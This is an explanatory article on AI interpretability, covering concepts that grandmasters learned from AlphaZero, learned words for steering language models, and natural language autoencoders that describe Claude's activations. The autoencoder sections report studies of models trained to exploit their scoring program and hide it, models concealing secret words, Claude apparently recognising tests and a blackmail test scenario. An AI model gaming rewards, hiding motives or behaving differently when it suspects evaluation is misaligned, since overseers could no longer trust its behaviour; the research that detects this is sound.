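AlphaZero's move is also not always the one a person should learn. In one drawn endgame, it made a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that Black could play on without risk and hope for a human mistake. AlphaZero's training never rewarded it for making a position difficult for an opponent who might make mistakes.

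*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players improved after AlphaGo's unconventional play led them to break with traditional strategies. This supports the claim that people can learn from superhuman programs, but it doesn't show that extracting concept vectors helps them do so.

### One concept learned and one missed

A grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe as improving one's own pieces while exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position. In a phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square.

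The seemingly pointless detour matters because the pushed pawn leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth 6, and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose. In phase 3, the grandmaster found a move with a similar purpose, which forced a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White started play on the other side of the board.

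Chess players already knew how to provoke pawn weaknesses, but using one to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice was new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common.

One grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept that involves valuing space and active pieces above material. In phase 1, White was a pawn down, and the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move but missed the slow build-up behind it. In phase 3, AlphaZero again did not go after material and instead advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster rejected that move because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero's line continued with more pawn moves, which left the rook badly placed. The grandmaster's priorities may differ from AlphaZero's and be hard to unlearn, but with so few puzzles, the phase 3 puzzle may simply have been harder.

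The researchers also drew a graph linking each new concept vector to vectors for named concepts. The learned concept had a positive link to "space", meaning control of more of the board, and to "recapture". The missed concept had a link to rook activity and a negative link to king safety. These links fit the puzzles; in the missed concept's examples, for instance, AlphaZero pushes the pawns that shield its own king.

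But the names give only a rough idea of either concept. Gaining space is central to both, so a player can't tell from the word "space" which plan to follow. The graph also wasn't used to teach the grandmasters, who saw only positions and moves. It is best read as a hint for the researchers about where to look.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim that the final layers of a chess network they studied hold mostly alien concepts. If so, explanations in human terms will miss much of what makes the network strong. The network resembles a language model, has 270 million parameters, and plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight),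 in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18.

In the early layers, their best method detected well-defined concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Detectors trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions, dropping from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts.

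Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers match human thinking and its later ones drift away from it. Another explanation is that the network has already used the human concepts by the later layers and discarded them. By layer 15, its main task is to rate a move, and it can drop the information about knights that went into the rating. If a detector fails, the concept is hard to read at that point, but this doesn't necessarily mean that an alien concept has replaced it.

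The most flexible detector, a small neural network that takes all of a layer's activations as input, usually scored lowest. It probably had too few examples to learn from, since it received more information than the others. Too few examples may also partly explain low scores elsewhere. The drop on Chess960 could likewise come from detectors that don't transfer well to unfamiliar positions.

Results from other chess networks suggest the opposite. Schut and colleagues read themes from the same Strategic Test Suite out of AlphaZero's last shared layer with about 92% success, although the two studies used different measures. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), McGrath and colleagues found that the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) was clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level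 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues broke down the computation of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, and found many tactical considerations that people could recognise and test. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's concepts are human ones.

### The argument for new words

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without new vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for coining words so that people can discuss what they have learned. Chess players can call a familiar tactic a "fork" or a "pin", but AlphaZero's queen-sacrifice concept has no name, and even a paragraph of description may not capture it.

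Hewitt and colleagues argue that a good word has the right amount of detail. A complete record of AlphaZero's calculations would be exact but useless to a player. "AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague to predict a move. Words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes, because people stop using words that are too specific to reuse or too general to be informative. Speakers can also combine words, so a name for AlphaZero's concept would let them ask for more or less of it, or for the same plan with a different piece.

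One objection is that larger models will close the gap on their own. Within a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing good poems and working code, so the overlap between M and H has clearly grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react drastically to prompt changes that mean nothing to people, and that superhuman systems will by definition do things we don't yet know how to do.

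The reply is stronger for AlphaZero than for language models. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current models inherit their concepts from their training data and don't invent new ones. If so, a model trained on human writing should have fewer alien concepts than AlphaZero, which trained without human games. But inherited material can still produce odd meanings, as when Gemma uses "lack" to mean "brief".

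The other objection is that existing language is enough, because people can always combine familiar words into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues reply that relying on long descriptions would be impractical. Experiments can at least partly test this claim about efficiency.

### What learned words can do

In these experiments, as in the one with "lack", researchers train only the numbers that encode a new word, so the model's behaviour doesn't change when nobody uses the word.

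Hewitt and colleagues trained one of their first new words to make Gemma's answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. After 100 guesses, the chance that at least one matched a randomly chosen target was only about 20%, while random guessing would reach 69% after ten. Adding the new word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied and greatly raised that chance.

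They also trained a word to convey one of the machine's concepts to people. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for an answer that was "extremely" this new word, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" it. This suggests that Gemma's concept of a good answer includes rich language and excludes refusals. However, the effect on its scores was small, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

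In the later tests on seven concepts, new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the target, while the longer descriptions based on Gemma's own answers closed 83%. The descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words for most of the concepts. The clearest exception was using "like" often, for which the new word closed the whole gap and the description closed 32%.

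Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions on another model, Mistral 7B:

| Target behaviour | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by an English instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Answers suitable for children | 69.2% | 85.7% |

These results support the objection that existing language is enough, but the choice of concepts tilted the test in its favour. "Short" and "suitable for children" already have English names, and Park and colleagues had used the same English instructions to create the training examples. A fairer test of new words needs a concept that is hard to describe.

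Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, gives a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. This is the best evidence that a learned word can convey something that is hard to put into English, although they compared the word only with examples, not with the best possible written description.

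The evidence on combining words is mixed. Park and colleagues trained their two words separately, and when they used them together, the share of the gap closed for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, including on examples that combined them. When they asked for all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.39 for examples in the prompt. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that words for new skills also combined with skills absent from their training, more reliably than two other lightweight training methods. Researchers have also started to use learned words in safety training. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a new word, then removed the word before deployment. This worked for some behaviours and failed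 for others.

All these experiments measure how a model responds to a word, not whether the word helps a person understand the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test of that understanding, in which a model teaches someone a machine concept through examples and quizzes, and the person then predicts whether the concept applies to new cases. The grandmasters took a similar test, but they only had to find good moves. They never had to say which positions shared a concept, and they had no word for the concept.

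## Translating a language model's activations into English

AlphaZero's concepts had no names, so the grandmasters had to infer them from its moves. Language models already write English, and in May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way to use this ability to describe a model's own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns one activation into a few short paragraphs of ordinary English, without new words of the kind Hewitt and colleagues propose.

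### What earlier methods left to the reader

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in a model's activation space and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The directions come without names, so a person or a language model has to read the texts where a direction is most active and write a label, such as "chocolate in recipes".

Labelling the directions in a model's activations has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million of them in GPT-2, an early language model, would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the direction will be active. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that merely tends to occur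 alongside what the direction represents. Even with good labels, the reader gets a weighted list and has to work out what the labels mean together.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Their answers are easy to read, but users have to think of the right question, as they do with TCAV. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the questions changed their oracles' test scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced an unrelated, made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

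### A round trip through English

A natural language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of the model under study, which itself stays unchanged. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The activation takes the place of one token (a word or piece of a word) in the verbalizer's fixed prompt. The second copy, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives only the verbalizer's text and produces a list of numbers meant to match the original activation.

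Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, and let z be the text that the verbalizer (AV) writes about it. The reconstructor (AR) turns z back into numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. It earns a high reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation with little error, so nobody has to label the activations.

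Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and there are only two activations. (The numbers are invented.)

| Input | Activation | Verbalizer's text | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
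|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history of Korea | (1, 0) | "Korean history" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| Instructions for bread | (−1, 0) | "a bread recipe" | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |

The loss is the average error, 0.24. The average activation is (0, 0), and its squared distance from each original is 1, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76.

### What keeps the text readable

If the verbalizer writes "a bread recipe" for the Korean history text and "Korean history" for the bread recipe, and the reconstructor learns the same swap, the rebuilt activations and the loss stay the same, although both descriptions are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that this holds for any one-to-one relabelling of the descriptions, as long as the reconstructor undoes it. The descriptions could even be gibberish. This resembles concept leakage, except that words, rather than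 decimal places, carry information that a reader can't see.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in early experiments, when some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. They now begin with ordinary training on summaries. To write the summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

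During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this style. In simplified form, its reward becomes

$$-\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 - \beta\,\text{KL},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the summaries. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.01, a change that cuts the error from 0.24 to 0.20 is worth making only if it adds less than 4 to the divergence.

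Both measures help keep the text in recognisable English, but neither checks whether it is true. Claude also guesses the summaries from the passage rather than the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Better rebuilding, worse writing

The summaries alone typically give a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On one text classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

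Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on exact wording. But these tests would miss a code based on meaning, because if "a bread recipe" stood for Korean history, its French translation would too.

The descriptions became steadily less well written during training, which did not reward good writing. False claims about the input, which researchers call confabulations, remained common at a roughly constant rate. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention.

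Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check important findings by other means.

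All these rates concern the input text, which anyone can consult. They don't show how often claims about the model's own processing are true.

Reading many activations also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

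Researchers can test a claim about a model's processing by changing the activation and seeing what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the next line. The text also contained made-up details, including a phrase about a white jacket.

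They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Then they ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

$$\Delta = AR(\text{edited text}) - AR(\text{original text}).$$

Using the difference removes whatever the two rebuilt activations have in common, including shared errors. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break, with α setting the strength:

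$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read a layer that earlier research had linked to planning, but not in Opus 4.6.

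The experiment shows that the activation influences the rhyme, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this weakness. The user asked Opus for a random odd number, while the instructions behind the conversation revealed a reward for even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made odd answers much more common, while a random change of the same kind had less effect.

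They take this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but argue that it could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and it apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

### Why Claude replied in Russian

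Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the only obvious clue in the prompt was the word "vodka". But the verbalizer's texts began to mention Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

In five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

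The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

The search could have found nothing, so its result is good evidence that the descriptions can point to a real cause. The result supports their general theme more than their details, because a model could learn to associate certain kinds of English prompt with Russian replies without representing anything about the user's first language.

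Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought to ask an activation oracle about this. Asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker would also have suggested the answer.

### The diamond and the camera

When a verbalizer describes what a model represents, we need a way to tell whether it is just producing what a person would expect to hear. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed a version of this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

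In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the picture still shows it. The system may represent the theft internally even though the footage looks normal. Researchers therefore train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

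Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that translates what the system represents will do well on these cases, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer for training.

The rebuilding objective avoids part of this problem because it doesn't reward agreement with a person's beliefs. If the theft changes the activation, omitting it from the text makes the activation harder to rebuild. But if the theft accounts for 1% of the variance, omitting it lowers the FVE by only about 0.01. The verbalizer could also convey the theft through a false statement that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. And the verbalizer's initial training teaches it to write what Claude would infer from the visible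 text, much like the reporter that describes the footage.

### Information that isn't in the input

Some tests show that verbalizers can do more than summarise the input. One used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data that implanted the motive found it 12% to 15% of the time with the paper's method, and less than 3% of the time without it.

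The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the same implanted knowledge. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge instead of the activation.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a cleaner test on four language models, each with three versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. Versions of the same model received identical input but the answers differed, so the verbalizer can't have been rewriting the input.

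Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues also recovered the hidden word from most models of this kind by giving the verbalizer the difference between the activations of the altered and original models (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested knowledge that a model had picked up in ordinary training. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the method adds less when a stronger model can read the input.

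### Good rebuilding with false text

These successes don't mean that rebuilding rewards the truth. Zhang and Turner trained two verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. One began with ordinary summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, they checked the claims against 1,000 new texts:

| Initial summaries | Final FVE | Correct claims before the main training | Correct claims after it |
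|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer first trained on false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well, but almost nothing it wrote was true. The choice of initial summaries clearly matters, although training removed some useless material. When Zhang and Turner ended every initial summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training.

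The last word of the input may explain part of the result. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about that word, and Claude tended to quote the word correctly even when told to write falsehoods. A verbalizer that began with only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. A high FVE may therefore depend heavily on the last word and little on the rest of the description. Zhang and Turner used a fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training texts, so the figures may not apply to larger systems.

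In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model. The change clearly affected the rebuilt activation for only about 2% of specific claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a separate check, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

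Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on invented stories and marketplace listings, where the true content of every activation was known. All five ordinary training runs produced private codes, which were false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true claims, but the codes helped it little.

Text full of errors can still be informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested all four of Anthropic's released autoencoders. They gave another language model only the verbalizer's text and asked it to pick the real continuation of the input from ten candidates. They also counted the claims that the input contradicted or did not support:

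| Model under study | Correct continuation chosen | Contradicted or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The count of unsupported claims is strict because it includes claims that the input neither confirms nor rules out. But the table shows that a description can identify the subject of a text while getting most of the details wrong. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king can still tell the reader that the text is about Korean history.

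Lek and colleagues also repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as rebuilding improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate stayed flat. The two groups used different models and different standards for a false claim, so the results may not conflict. Neither group found the decline that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought the objective might produce, because deleting true claims from a description harmed rebuilding more, on average, than deleting false ones.

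When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but also became vague. For example, a list of music genres became a "music listing" with "indie style". Adding the reward only for a short final stage improved accuracy with little extra vagueness.

They also found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. After the first 100 rounds, the FVE kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method the model had used to solve a maths problem. Lek and colleagues changed the objective so that the reconstructor learns the range of activations that fit a text rather than a single best guess. This limited the growth in false claims and kept most of the gain in usefulness.

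### What the model did with a hint

Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model then used the description to try to pick out the true account. It scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, where 0% means the right description helped no more than one from a different conversation and 100% is a perfect score. When given the conversation itself, it scored nearly 100%.

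The more important test concerned whether a hint had caused the model's answer, because reading the conversation doesn't reveal this. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to D when the prompt adds that a professor favours D. In another case, the professor favours B and the model keeps its answer of B. Both transcripts show the model giving the answer the professor favours, so Denamganaï had to run the questions without the hint to learn which answers the hint had changed.

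The activations contained information about this. On general-knowledge questions, a linear classifier told the two kinds of case apart with a score of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier could have relied partly on the models' knowledge of which hinted answers were wrong, but it scored 0.84 for Qwen on questions where that knowledge could not help. That figure is imprecise because there were few such questions.

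None of the verbalizers' 465 texts for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. Automated readers of these texts scored at most 8% on Denamganaï's scale. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that further training did not help. They suggested that activations might contain little information about what would have happened without the hint. Denamganaï's classifier suggests that, at least in Qwen and Gemma, the activations contained this information and the verbalizers left it out. This resembles the missing diamond case, except that the verbalizers omitted the fact instead of denying it.

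### Does Claude know when it is being tested?

Safety researchers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave better when it does. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer's texts suggested this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In most of the tests where the texts suggested this suspicion, the model's own output never mentioned it.

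Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that suspicion. They rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, and they altered the activations to make the model represent being tested more or less strongly. The share of descriptions that mentioned the suspicion generally changed as expected, though some of the changes after rewriting were small enough to be noise.

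Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the activation represented an artificial style of prompt or a familiar test format. The changes show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that it is a belief about being tested.

A model may suspect that it is being tested even when none of the descriptions mention it. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, but the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number containing such statements. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a statement did not mention the suspicion.

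Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. For example, the first part might list words that occur with the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second might be the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the score doesn't support the claim about softening.

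Researchers would test that claim with the method used on the couplet. They would edit the claim and run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the claim remains unverified. If it changes, they would add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model delivers bad news more bluntly.

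## What the cases have in common and what each loses in fidelity

In seven of the eight cases, the explanation restated a model's inputs or activations in terms the reader was expected to know already. In the eighth, four grandmasters learned something new from AlphaZero's moves.

| Case | Explainee | Mismatch | Who chose the vocabulary | Model changed? | How researchers measured fidelity | Did people understand more? |
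|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | Graduate students | Single pixels mean nothing | A segmentation algorithm | No | Surrogate's fit; recovery of known features | Probably: 25 of 27 named snow, up from 12, but with no comparison group |
| Credit score | Refused applicant | Familiar inputs, hidden or complex use of them | The lender or its software | No | Uniformity of outcomes within each range | Not tested with ranges |
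| Child welfare | Screeners | 461 inputs, some confusingly worded | Researchers, after screeners' comments | No | Contributions add up to the score | Not measured, though screeners found the list helpful |
| Retinopathy | Eye doctor | Activations mean nothing | The user | No | Networks whose use of captions was known | Not tested |
| Knee X-rays | Radiologist | Activations mean nothing | Designers, from radiologists' findings | Yes | Built in for the numbers; leakage tests for the names | Not tested; researchers simulated the corrections |
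| Games | Player | Game states have no words | The user in principle, often researchers in practice | No | Comparison with the game's real rules | Yes, about the game: players finished sooner than with a heatmap |
| Chess | Grandmasters | Concepts no person had | Nobody; an algorithm found unnamed vectors | No | Unseen examples; a weaker network's progress | Possibly: 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after, with no comparison group |
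| Claude's activations | Safety researchers | Activations mean nothing | A language model trained on another model's summaries | No | Rebuilding the activation; editing it | Not tested, though researchers traced one fault to its cause |

The last column has the most gaps. Sokol and Flach would test an explanation by questioning the person afterwards, as schools do after teaching. They add that people notice how little they understand something when they have to explain it. Three of the cases came close to such a test, because students had to name the cue, players had to use the rule and grandmasters had to solve new puzzles. A screener who calls a list helpful has not been tested in this way.

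### The loss that no surrogate can repair

An explanation can fail to match its model for two reasons. Its units may merge cases for which the model gives different outputs, or its surrogate may use the units poorly. The squared error is exactly the sum of two terms, one for each reason.

Let f(X) be the model's output for a random input X, h(X) the description of that input, and g a surrogate that sees only the description. Let m(z) be the model's average output over all inputs with the description z. Then

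$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(h(X)))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid h(X))\big]}_{\text{vocabulary loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(m(h(X))-g(h(X)))^2\big]}_{\text{surrogate loss}}.$$

This follows from writing the error f − g as (f − m) + (m − g) and squaring it. Among inputs that share a description, m − g is constant and f − m averages zero, so their product averages zero and only the two squared terms remain.

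The vocabulary loss is the variation in the model's output among inputs with the same description. It does not depend on the surrogate g, so no choice of g can reduce it. The surrogate loss is zero if g gives the model's average output for each description.

Take the lender that refuses everyone with an income below 32,000, and suppose that incomes are spread evenly between 25,000 and 40,000. The model refuses 7/15 of the people in that range and accepts 8/15. With 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, the best single answer for the whole range is 7/15, and its expected squared error is

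$$\tfrac{7}{15}\left(\tfrac{8}{15}\right)^2 + \tfrac{8}{15}\left(\tfrac{7}{15}\right)^2 = \tfrac{7}{15}\times\tfrac{8}{15} = \tfrac{56}{225} \approx 0.25.$$

A yes-or-no output has a variance of at most 0.25, so for this model the range is almost as uninformative as a range can be. Splitting it at 32,000 reduces the loss to zero because everyone on each side gets the same decision. Splitting it at the rounder figure of 30,000 leaves a loss of about 0.11.

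An average over all applicants can hide the problem. If a quarter of applicants fall in this range and the other ranges contain no cut-off, the average loss is only about 0.06. All of the loss is among people near the cut-off, who have the most use for an explanation.

Sokol and Flach compared quartiles with decision trees using scores that estimate this quantity from samples. The squared error within each group estimates the vocabulary loss directly, and for yes-or-no outputs the Gini impurity is twice the variance.

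Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a similar minimum for concepts inside a network. Their "model completeness error" is the smallest error with which any allowed function of the concepts can reproduce the model's output. If every function is allowed, its square is the vocabulary loss. They also bound it for methods that turn an activation into concepts and back again:

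$$\text{model completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The fidelity error is the change in the output when the rest of the network runs on the reconstructed activation. The rest of the network can magnify a difference in the activation by at most a factor of L. In a made-up example where L is 10 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the fidelity error is at most 5. Accurate reconstruction therefore guarantees a small fidelity error only if L is not too large. A large reconstruction error does not prove that the fidelity error is large, because the missing part of the activation may not affect the output.

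### Where each case loses fidelity

All of the error in the income explanation is vocabulary loss. A weighted sum of a constant and one yes-or-no unit can give any output for yes and any output for no, so no formula using that description could be more accurate than LIME's.

In the "not bad" review, by contrast, the four combinations of words have four different descriptions, so the vocabulary loss is zero. The weighted squared error of 0.04 comes entirely from forcing the model's outputs into a sum. Adding a unit for the pair removed this error, even though the unit contains no information beyond the two words.

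For **image patches**, surrogate loss dominates on the altered copies that LIME uses. Sokol and Flach note that, for a single picture and a fixed masking colour, each string of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one altered picture, so the vocabulary did not cause the modest fit with text boxes on scanned documents. Vocabulary loss dominates for changes that patches cannot describe, such as removing a sepia tone.

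Most of the credit explanation's loss comes from its ranges. The child welfare explanation's full list has almost no loss of either kind, because the model is linear and the contributions add up to its score. Kůr and colleagues prove a similar result for concepts. When the output is a weighted sum of concepts plus a constant, three common ways of assigning contributions agree and recover the output exactly. Sibyl's default screen is incomplete because it shows only ten of 461 factors.

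In the retinopathy case, the main danger is vocabulary loss from signs the doctor never thought to test. An extreme example is a model that checks for an odd number of 1s, where omitting a single input makes the vocabulary loss equal to the whole variance of 0.25.

The exact concept values in the **knee** network have no loss of either kind, because the network computes the grade from them. But a doctor who reads only "spur present" can't tell knee A (grade 1) from knee B (grade 3), so the vocabulary loss is 1. Leakage hides this loss from anyone who checks only the accuracy of the grades.

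For the **games**, an explanation that correctly identifies the missing precondition loses little information about the failed move. Vocabulary loss is the main loss when the player's list of concepts lacks the relevant one, and an empty list of candidates can be a sign of this.

In **chess**, existing words are the main obstacle. Suppose "gaining space" applies equally often to positions where AlphaZero prepares a queen sacrifice and those where it does not. Predicting the sacrifice from that phrase alone then has a vocabulary loss of 0.25, no better than a coin toss.

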